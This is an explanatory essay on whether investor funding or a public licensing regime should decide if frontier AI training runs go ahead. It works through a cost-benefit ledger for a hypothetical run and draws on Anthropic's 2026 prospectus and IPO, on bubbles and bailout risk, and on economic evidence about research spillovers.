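# Should investors or a licensing authority decide which frontier AI training runs go ahead?

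## Two ways to decide whether a frontier training run should go ahead

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is among the most capable in the world when it appears. Only a few companies make such models; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best known. They do so through training runs, which are computations that usually take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and produce a new model or a large improvement to an old one. Runs at this scale cost so much that someone outside the research team has to approve them, and for now that is mostly the developer's investors. Some researchers, legislators and chief executives of the developers think a public authority should have to approve them as well.

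### What the money buys

Capability investment is money that a developer spends to make its models more capable, mainly on computing power, staff and data for training. The final training run is a small part of this spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research computing in 2024, of which only some $500m went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for basic research, synthetic training data and scaling experiments, which are smaller runs that show how a design is likely to behave at full size. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's estimates, puts the most expensive single run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that the run used up.

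Budgets have grown sharply since 2024. OpenAI has committed to about $50bn of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Not all of that is investment in capabilities, since the same chips also answer customers' questions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the company's prospectus that at least $5.93bn of Anthropic's $8.95bn computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which build the data centres, together spent more than $210bn on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined plans for the full year at between $720bn and $740bn. That total covers everything from chips to Amazon's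 warehouses, so it shows the scale of investment overall but is a poor measure of spending on training.

A single model can be worth so much because its developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one copy takes a few dozen.

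### The funding rule

Under the funding rule, a run goes ahead if and only if investors will pay for it. The usual argument is that if a run is valuable, investors will fund it. This argument has no obvious single author or source. It is the general case for letting capital markets choose projects, applied to AI.

The case for letting investors decide is a good one. Customers do not knowingly pay more for a model than it is worth to them, so a developer's revenue, if anything, underestimates the model's value to its users. Investors, unlike officials, lose their own money when they misjudge whether that revenue will cover the cost. There are also many investors, so a developer that one fund turns down can try another, whereas a refusal from the country's only licensing office is final.

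The phrase "if, and only if" combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The no-veto claim is that nobody should stop a run that investors are willing to fund. The no-subsidy claim is that nobody should make taxpayers fund a run that investors have declined.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued publicly for the no-subsidy claim. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. With a guarantee, taxpayers cover the lender's loss if the borrower fails, so lenders have less reason to check whether the project is sound. Friar withdrew the remark after fierce criticism, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI chief, ruled out a federal bailout. Altman then wrote that "governments should not pick winners or losers" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make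 bad business decisions, as The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reported. But OpenAI had itself recently asked for AI data centres to qualify for American manufacturing incentives, which are also public money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

The no-veto claim is usually associated with Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who defends "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes his view as being that the state should only enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. Nuclear power is the historical example that makes this view persuasive. Regulators made reactors so expensive that countries kept burning other fuels, and Winter and Bullock, who are not libertarians on this question, accept that the resulting air pollution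 has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

Altman did not oppose a government veto on training runs when he addressed Congress in 2023. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes him asking for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Someone can consistently want the state to have the power to forbid a run without wanting it to fund one.

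### The licensing rule

Under a licensing rule, a run, a release or a developer needs permission from a public authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a full argument for applying this rule to training itself. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already write safety cases. Finally, regulators would have to approve each run beforehand, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A run could go ahead only if its developer showed that the risks were low.

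Belfield argues for intervening before a model is trained because developers and governments often discover what it can do only after training, and sometimes only after release. By then someone may have stolen it, or it may already have done serious harm. A regulator therefore needs a way to estimate a model's capabilities in advance, and the best available proxy is the amount of computation the training run will use. The threshold that had emerged when he wrote was 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in a training run. He expects the burden to be light, because only a few companies can train above such a threshold, they do so once or twice a year, and they plan these runs at length anyway.

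The scheme depends on Belfield's stated assumption that progress will keep requiring huge, visible concentrations of chips. He concedes that the scheme loses much of its point if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with much less computing, or if developers learn to spread a run over many small sites.

Many people favor neither rule. Winter and Bullock think that leaving decisions to the market would be untenable once a technology as militarily important as nuclear fission arrives, since hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. They also think a strict licensing regime today would be a mistake, because governments have a bad record of predicting where a technology will go and find it hard to undo rules. They want the state to invest heavily now in expertise, information and legal powers, but mostly refrain from using those powers until the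 need is clear.

American practice in late 2026 is still closer to the funding rule. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord Trump signed with the heads of the leading AI companies in September is voluntary and that he has encouraged "self-policing", though Democrats intend to change that when they take control of Congress in 2027.

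### Training, release, developers and owners

"Licensing AI" can refer to four different decisions, and a person may reasonably want the state to make one of them but not the others.

Belfield's pre-approval concerns the decision to train a model. The decision to release it is separate, and the familiar comparison with medicines fits release much better. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments on a product, combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. The FDA, the American drug regulator, can work this way because the drug exists before the trials begin. Before a training run there is no product to test, so permission to train has to rest on a forecast. Belfield would require permission both to train and to release. So would the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative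 Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something in between on 30 November, with compulsory risk assessments before training and a government power to block models that officials judge unsafe after independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

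Licensing can also apply to organisations, by deciding which of them may be developers. Belfield would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight, which amounts to a licence to be in the business. A particular objection to this version of licensing is that it protects companies already in the business. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, makes this objection after fairly stating the case for licensing, which is that a government that limits who can build the most advanced models can see what they build and steer it.

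Governments could also own frontier training projects, in whole or in part. Belfield also explores a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier runs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the American government to go further, forbidding private work on the most powerful systems and spending trillions of dollars on its own project. Under public ownership, officials would still have to decide which runs are worth their cost, but without investors' bids to guide them.

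### A ledger for one run

We can compare the rules by putting everything that matters about a run into a single sum. The private value of a run is what the developer and its investors expect to earn from it. Its social value is all the gains minus all the losses, whoever receives or bears them. An externality is a gain or loss that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. A neighbour who breathes a factory's smoke bears one, and so would the victims of an attack carried out with the help of an AI model.

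Investors fund a run if

V > C

and the run is socially worthwhile if

V + S − B − pH > C.

| Term | Meaning | Hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|
| V | The developer's operating margin: revenue from the model minus the cost of running it for customers | $12bn |
| C | The cost of the run, including the experiments, data and staff behind it | $10bn |
| S | Benefits to others, which the developer does not collect | still open |
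| B | Profit that the developer takes from rivals | still open |
| p | The probability that the run leads to a catastrophe | still open |
| H | The size of that catastrophe, in money | still open |

The numbers for this hypothetical run are invented. The $10bn cost, C, is far above any estimate for a final run alone, but it covers the whole effort. At OpenAI's 2024 proportions, the final run would account for about $1bn of it. V and C are in today's money, adjusted for delay and for the risk that the model sells badly. Since V exceeds C by $2bn, investors fund the run. The remaining terms are assigned values one at a time, starting with S.

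B is listed among the social losses because V includes profit taken from rivals. Suppose the new model wins over a customer on whom a rival used to make a dollar of profit. That dollar now counts towards V, but it has only changed hands, so it has to be subtracted from the social sum. If the customer also gets a better model, the improvement is a real gain. The part he pays for appears in V, and the rest appears in S.

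The probability p is only the risk that this run adds. If a developer abroad would train an equivalent model a month later regardless of what happens at home, p is small because most of the danger would exist anyway, but so would most of S. Winter and Bullock raise this point against restrictions that only democracies would obey. The social test also requires H to be finite. Some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite loss, in which case a run with any p above zero fails the test, however large the benefits. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits might be just as unlimited, since a powerful system could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If both sides are infinite, the subtraction is undefined and the test can't give an answer.

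Investors would fund the run in the table even if B + pH exceeded S by more than $2bn, which would make the run a net loss to society. They could also make the opposite error. If V were only $9bn, they would decline the run, even though society would benefit from it if S exceeded B + pH by more than $1bn. Licensing cannot correct that second error, because a licence permits a run but does not fund it.

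A licensing authority doesn't automatically apply the social test either. Investors look at V and C, while Belfield's regulator looks mainly at p and H. That regulator could refuse a run with a modest risk and enormous benefits, although the word "acceptably" in "acceptably safe" leaves some room to weigh risk against benefits. Winter and Bullock similarly object that the strictest form of the precautionary principle, under which a developer must prove an activity harmless before starting it, leaves out the harm that a refusal can do.

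The calculation also depends on when the authority steps in. Once a model is finished, the $10bn has already been spent, so C drops out and release is worthwhile if V + S − B − pH > 0, where p is now the risk that release adds. A model can pass this test even if training it was not worthwhile. Investors will also anticipate the release decision. If they expect a one in six chance of refusal, and a refused model earns nothing, their expected margin falls from $12bn to $10bn and the run breaks even. If they expect a higher chance of refusal, they won't fund the run, so licensing only releases can also prevent training.

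## How investors decide, and when their judgement can be trusted

Investors fund the hypothetical $10bn run because they expect it to earn them $12bn. They have to estimate the $12bn before the model exists, by forecasting what it will be able to do, what customers will pay for it and how soon rivals will match it.

### Working out what a run is worth

The forecast of capability starts from scaling experiments. A language model learns by predicting text, and its average error, the loss, falls in a regular way as developers use more computation. They fit a curve to their small runs, usually of the form

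L(X) = E + A·X<sup>−α</sup>

where X is the amount of computation, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants estimated from the small runs. Then they read off the loss at full size. For the loss itself this works remarkably well: OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But customers don't pay for a lower loss. They pay for a model that can, say, repair a large program unaided, and the step from loss to skills like that is much less reliable. A careful investor therefore works with a range of possible models.

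Revenue is harder to forecast. According to Mint, Anthropic in effect puts its possible market at $40tn, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. That figure is an upper limit and helps very little in predicting next year's sales. Existing customers are a better guide, though they can leave quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay only for what they use, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

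The sales forecast also needs an end date, because a frontier model can be sold at a high price only until rivals release something as good. According to the share prospectus discussed in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, models that Anthropic had released in the six months to the end of September 2026 brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. That figure probably overstates what a new run adds, because many of those customers switched from Anthropic's older models and would have kept paying for them for a while. An investor should count only the revenue that the developer would lose by skipping the run.

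Next, investors subtract the costs of running and selling the model. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. Finally, investors discount future income. If they want a return of 20% a year on something this risky, $1.20 in a year is worth $1 to them today.

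For the hypothetical run, suppose the model will bring in an extra $1.8bn a month, averaged over good and bad outcomes, for the 12 months before rivals catch up, and nothing extra after that. The developer keeps two-thirds, and the money arrives on average a year after investors commit. Then

V = (12 × $1.8bn × 2/3) ÷ 1.2 = $12bn.

In this example, each month of lead is worth $1bn. If rivals catch up after ten months, the run breaks even. If they catch up after nine, V is $9bn and investors should refuse to fund the run. But investors know least about the length of the lead, because it depends on work that competitors keep secret.

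### The case for trusting the answer

The classic argument for leaving such judgements to the market comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. Nobody can pass this second kind on to a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter to the decision. So Hayek wanted the "man on the spot" to decide, learning from prices what he needs to know about everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to find out whether a mine has closed or somebody has invented a new use for it.

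This applies to both halves of the funding test. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year by the end of September 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Each has some idea of what Claude saves it, and no ministry could collect all those estimates and keep them up to date. On the cost side, if a hospital or another developer wants the same chips and electricity, the price rises, so the developer planning a training run has to allow for those other uses without knowing what they are.

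Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that someone still has to choose the experts. Whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen is a scientific question, and a bank doesn't learn the answer by using the model for paperwork. His argument therefore supports investors' estimates of V and C much more than their guesses about p and H. He was also thinking mostly of constant small adjustments, and complained that economists paid too much attention to rare decisions like building a factory, which a frontier run closely resembles.

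Investors also lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to revise their estimates. The Standard reports that some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2tn to $1.5tn after the company showed them its finances in the autumn of 2026. Investors who keep getting it wrong run out of money. A developer that repeatedly spends $10bn to earn $9bn eventually has to stop, even if nobody admits the mistake, whereas a public programme can continue as long as it has political support.

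The drawback of being free to try another investor after a refusal is that the most optimistic investor ends up deciding. Suppose a run is really worth $9bn, five investors could each afford it, and each has a one in five chance of overestimating its value enough to pay for it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. Sensible investors will wonder why the others declined, which lowers that chance. It also helps if pessimists can bet against the developer. While Anthropic was private, people who thought it overvalued could do little except not invest. Now that it is listed, they can sell its shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

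### What the first welfare theorem requires

Economists have a more formal version of the case for markets, the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, a market in equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In plain words, the conditions are these:

- Nobody outside a transaction gains or loses from it.
- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
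- Everyone knows what they are buying and what could go wrong.
- People can trade everything they care about, including insurance against every possible event.
- However much people have, they would always like a little more of something.

Fairness is a separate matter. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto optimal.

Frontier AI clearly fails several of these conditions. It can harm outsiders, and Mint reports that Anthropic has warned it may be unable to insure against a catastrophe. It also fails the condition that no seller can influence prices. When that condition holds, competition pushes prices down to the cost of serving one more customer. The economist Harold Hotelling pointed out that a project with a large upfront cost can never recover it at such prices. Anthropic spends about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar it takes in. If it could charge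 only those 15 cents, it would have nothing left to pay for training. Private funding of a frontier run therefore depends on the market power that the theorem rules out.

None of this shows that an official would do better. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, a government that knows no more than anyone else can still, in principle, improve on the market's outcome. But it would have to choose the right intervention, and Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster had earlier shown that when one condition for efficiency fails, restoring another can make matters worse. For instance, a regulator who forced developers to cut their prices would reduce their market power but also reduce V, and so stop some runs that are worth their cost.

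### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus American companies publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The company had raised $141.1bn in its six years, according to Mint, and still held about $131.7bn of cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
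| Revenue | $1.2bn | $16.3bn | $17.0bn |
| Spending on computing | $2.3bn | $8.9bn | $9.9bn |
| Operating result | −$2.1bn | −$0.7bn | −$0.6bn |

An amended filing of 2 November shows that Anthropic lost $567m in the third quarter, after making its first operating profit, $974m, in the second. The loss included a $2bn non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made about $1.4bn, more than in the second quarter. The net loss of $80.7bn for the first half is an even poorer guide to how the business is doing. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it arose because the company's value went up, which forced it to revalue notes that investors can convert into shares. He counts the company as profitable because its operations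 brought in $3.9bn more cash than they used in those six months.

Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. In the amended filing it put them at $895.4bn, nearly all for computing. About $70bn falls due in the first 12 months, and the rest of what it expects to pay before the end of 2030 averages about $116bn a year. finanzen.at puts its revenue at an annual rate of $81bn at the end of October, so sales would have to grow by more than 40% to cover computing in those later years, with nothing left for staff or partner fees. Growth has already slowed, although a 40% rise seems modest for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), the company will need revenue of hundreds of billions a year to recoup its commitments. It could struggle if demand for products like Claude Code, its programming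 tool, is close to saturation.

Investors saw all this and still bought Anthropic's shares. The company priced them at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, after investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it was selling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Together with a private sale of $26bn, the offering came to about $107bn. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On 2 December they closed at $111.78.

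Those buyers got a share of the profits and very little control. The seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. They hold it through a company in which each has an equal say. Another special share will let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, appoint a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

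### Who decides once the money is in the bank

Investors fund a company, though the funding rule assumes that they approve each run. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has about $230bn in cash and probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future. It could pay for 23 runs like the hypothetical one without asking anybody, though some of that cash has to cover its computing contracts.

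Other developers have long been able to start training runs that no outside investor has reviewed. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do at Alphabet, Google's parent, and both companies can pay for training out of advertising profits. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend the surplus on bad ones instead of returning it to shareholders. Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell, and a falling share price hurts founders and staff who own a lot of stock. This does restrain the companies, but slowly, and because the share price reflects the whole business, a bad run inside a growing company may never affect it.

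Founder control can also stop a run that investors would fund. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He seems to have acted on this promise within two weeks. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated market report, lists among the news of 30 November that he had moved the start of training for the next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. Shareholders had no vote on the delay. Founder control differs from both the funding rule and the licensing rule because seven people who answer to neither investors nor the public make the final decision.

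### Bubbles

In a bubble, people buy an asset mainly because they expect to sell it to someone else for more. An investor who thinks a run is worth $9bn will still put up $10bn if he expects to sell his stake for $11bn before the model comes out. The funding test then measures what investors think other investors will pay.

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's shares whether this is happening. The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, put their fair value at $92, slightly more than the company sold them for. Other analysts disagree widely, and the price targets that MarketBeat lists include $120 from Wedbush and $300 from Arete.

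In the first seven trading days, the price ranged from $73.85 to $115.10, according to finanzen.at. The top of that range is 56% above the bottom, and Anthropic's prospects probably didn't change that much in under two weeks. If investors can be that unsure about a whole company with published accounts, the hypothetical run's 20% margin on the funding test doesn't mean much, because the model is unfinished. The comparison is somewhat unfair to investors, since a share's value depends on profits decades away, while a model earns most of its money within a year or so. Even so, investors are much better at telling a $30bn model from a $3bn one than a $12bn model from a $9bn one.

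### Suppliers who finance their customers

Many of Anthropic's investors also sell it chips or computing. Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans in November 2025 to invest up to $15bn in Anthropic after it had committed to buy $30bn of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters report. Amazon had invested $8bn and Google about $3bn by then, and both were expanding Anthropic's supply of computing. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reports that Amazon booked a $9.5bn gain on its stake in one quarter. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, all of which Anthropic pays, led the $26bn private sale that accompanied the listing. That sale brought in about a quarter of the money raised in November 2026.

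Critics call this circular finance. They worry that a supplier will fund a run that an independent investor would refuse, because the supplier gets the money back as sales. Suppose a run needs $10bn of chips, which cost the supplier $3bn to make, and will earn $9bn. An independent investor who funded the run would lose $1bn. The supplier would gain $6bn, because it gets its $10bn back when the developer buys the chips, spends $3bn making them and collects the $9bn.

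This only works if the chips would otherwise go unsold. If another customer would pay $10bn for them, the supplier can make $7bn by selling to that customer instead and has no reason to back the bad run. If no other customer wants the chips, the run isn't such a waste for society either, because it uses $3bn of resources to produce something worth $9bn. Chips are scarce for now. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors demand regularly exceeds the computing it has available, so its suppliers are probably not funding it to sell chips that nobody else would buy.

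The damage to investors' information is more serious. Someone who sees Nvidia's sales rising may take them as independent evidence that AI is profitable, when some of the money came from Nvidia. If Anthropic's revenue disappointed, the same companies would also lose a customer and part of the value of their shares in it at once. Anthropic is at risk from its partners too. It has warned that it may not get all the capacity it has contracted for if they can't raise the money to buy chips, according to The Standard.

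### Contracts that cannot be cancelled

Investors normally limit their mistakes by funding a project in stages and stopping when the early results are bad. Long computing contracts take away much of that option. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its largest agreements run for five to ten years. According to Tom's Hardware, it must pay Google at least $114.5bn and Amazon at least $110bn whether or not it uses the computing, and it can leave either agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it. The big exception is its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, worth up to $120.5bn, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

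Suppose the developer has already committed to buying $8bn of computing for the hypothetical $10bn run. When the scaling results come in, it can still avoid spending only the other $2bn. If the results are poor and V drops to $5bn, the run would fail the original test by a wide margin. The developer will still go ahead, and given the contracts it is right to, because $5bn is more than $2bn. If it made a mistake, it did so a year or more earlier, when it signed for capacity without knowing what it would train.

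Anthropic treats its computing as a single pool, so it can use chips meant for training to serve customers instead. While customers want more than it can supply, every training run means giving up revenue it could have earned from them. If demand fell, the developer would give up less revenue by training, and it would have good reason to train on chips that would otherwise sit idle. It would then train more because demand had fallen, using chips it had contracted for when a shortage made those contracts look prudent.

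### Hopes of rescue

The case for trusting investors also weakens if they expect the state to cover their losses. Take a different $10bn project, which pays $18bn with probability one half and otherwise nothing. On average it returns $9bn and loses $1bn, so investors should refuse it. Now let the state promise to repay $6bn if it fails. The average return becomes

½ × $18bn + ½ × $6bn = $12bn

and investors fund it, expecting to gain $2bn. Taxpayers expect to lose $3bn. The project is exactly as bad as before, so $2bn of their loss is a gift to investors and the other $1bn is waste.

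A guarantee on a loan has the same effect. Suppose lenders put up $6bn of the cost and shareholders $4bn, and ignore interest. Without a guarantee, the lenders need $12bn back when the project succeeds to make up for the times it fails. Shareholders then get $6bn half the time, an average of $3bn, for their $4bn. With a guarantee, the lenders are repaid either way, so they ask for only $6bn. Shareholders then get $12bn half the time, an average of $6bn, and the project goes ahead.

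Even an uncertain prospect of a bailout can make the investment worthwhile. If investors think there is a chance q that the state will repay the $6bn, their average return is $9bn + q × $3bn, which exceeds the cost once q is above one third. Sacks ruled out a bailout in November 2025, but he could not bind a later government faced with a failing developer, so investors could still hope for one.

The amounts at stake have grown since then. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55bn at the end of 2025 to about $314bn nine months later, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI now plans to spend about $750bn on computing through 2030, according to Mint. If either stopped paying, the losses would spread to cloud companies, chip makers and their lenders, and a government might step in to protect them even if it did not want to help the developer. It could instead nationalise the failed developer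 and leave the shareholders with nothing, but that would not discourage lenders who expected to be repaid.

It is hard to say how much hopes of a rescue currently matter. Private buyers paid about $107bn for Anthropic's shares a year after Sacks's refusal, so developers evidently don't need an explicit promise of rescue to raise money on this scale. But a rescue usually protects shareholders last, so hopes of one would show up sooner in cheap loans to the companies that build data centres.

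### What a bubble leaves behind

Some people think bubbles are less wasteful than they look, because the equipment outlives the companies that paid for it. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined many investors, but the schemes that Parliament approved between 1844 and 1846 produced more than 6,000 miles of line, compared with about 10,000 miles in the British network today. American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but internet companies later used the spare capacity cheaply.

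Resale value alone isn't enough to defend the funding rule, because investors already count whatever they could sell after a failure. In the guarantee example, leftover equipment worth $2bn would let the project break even without any help from the state. The defence works only if there are also benefits that investors can't collect, such as the value of cheap fibre to people who never owned WorldCom shares. If those benefits are large, investors in a bubble may fund useful projects that careful investors would have refused, but they would do so by accident and would fund useless projects just as readily.

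The railway comparison also suits data centres better than training runs. Victorian cuttings and embankments still carry trains, and a data centre's buildings and power lines may last for decades. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner, and Anthropic's leases on the ones it gets through Broadcom run for only five years. The model that a training run produces becomes outdated even sooner than the chips.

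## Benefits investors cannot collect, and the case for public money

If investors turn down the hypothetical run because they expect it to earn only $9bn, the no-subsidy claim implies that the run should not go ahead. That is right only if the benefits the developer cannot collect are small, or if the run's harm offsets them. Economists have good evidence that most of the value of innovation goes to people other than the innovator. There is less evidence about AI, and none of it concerns a single training run.

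### How value escapes the developer

A developer can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay, because it doesn't know how much that is. Suppose a translator would pay $300 a month for a model and the subscription costs $20. She keeps the other $280, which economists call consumer surplus. Charging by use moves some of this surplus to the developer, since people who get more out of a model tend to use it more, but customers still keep much of it.

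Customers gain again when rivals imitate the model. Rivals can hire the people who built it, copy what they learn about its design, or train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Some then publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable chips can run such an open-weight model without paying its maker. In the essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that free and Chinese competitors trail the leading models by only a few months. Once a cheap substitute exists, the price falls and users keep most of what they used to pay the developer.

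Developers collect even less of the benefit from research they publish. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it without paying Google for the idea. Economists call benefits like these, which the developer cannot charge for, spillovers.

Security is another example. When a model finds a flaw in a free program that runs on millions of computers, all their owners are safer once somebody fixes it, though at most one customer paid for the search. Military strength also protects everyone in a country, whether or not they contribute, but the government can pay on everyone's behalf by buying from the developer, so V includes at least part of the benefit.

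Like p, S covers only what the run adds, which may be just a few months of these benefits before a rival would have provided them anyway. S is therefore much smaller than the total value of AI, which the surveys measure.

### Evidence from earlier innovations

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology innovators keep. New technology lets companies produce more cheaply, and they can keep the savings as profit or pass them on as lower prices. Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business since 1948 with companies' profits above a normal return on capital. He concluded that innovators kept about 3% of the value and customers received nearly all the rest.

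Nordhaus's estimate probably overstates S for a frontier training run. The hypothetical run earns $2bn more than its investors require, and if that were 3% of the total gain, the total would be about $67bn. Nordhaus counted all productivity growth, including what came from university science and better management, so innovators did not create all of the value they failed to collect. He also counted gains that last for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within a year or so.

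Other economists have looked at research spending company by company. This is difficult because one company's research gives useful ideas to firms that work on similar technology but also takes customers away from competitors. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by comparing which firms patent in the same fields with which firms sell in the same markets. A chip designer and a maker of medical scanners, for instance, might share a lot of technology but no customers.

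Another problem is that a promising field attracts research from many firms at once, so they may all do well without having learned from each other. Bloom and his co-authors dealt with this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to how promising their field was. They found that the social return to research was at least twice the private return, and that social returns were lower for small firms, which tend to work in technological niches. Frontier developers work in a very crowded field, so their spillovers may be larger than average.

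*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. It put the social return on an extra dollar of research at 57.7% and the private return at 13.6%, a ratio of about four. The size of the spillovers is less certain than those decimals suggest. When the paper used the tax changes, the estimated effect of other firms' research on a company's market value fell by two-thirds, although the effect on its productivity hardly changed.

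None of this work is about AI. Frontier developers keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them, which should reduce spillovers, but rivals catch up unusually fast. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Still, the studies make it very unlikely that S is close to zero.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

The best direct evidence about AI comes from surveys. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value of access. People who give up a tool also save its subscription fee, so the answers measure what users gain on top of the price.

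In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month per user, or $172bn a year across 115 million users. The newest estimate, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183bn for July 2026, up from $116bn a year earlier. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated $97bn for 2024, compared with about $7bn in American revenue for the main developers.

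These totals depend heavily on a small group. The median user in March would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be $16bn. About 12% of people refused even $500. The researchers count each of them at $500, so this group accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may depend on AI for their living, in which case $500 is too low. Others may just have disliked the question, since no money was on offer.

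The comparison with revenue also overstates the case for spillovers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172bn estimate with worldwide revenue of $14.2bn, but the revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses. Anthropic alone took in $17bn from all its customers in the third quarter of 2026. But the survey also leaves out what businesses gain beyond the price they pay, and everyone outside the United States.

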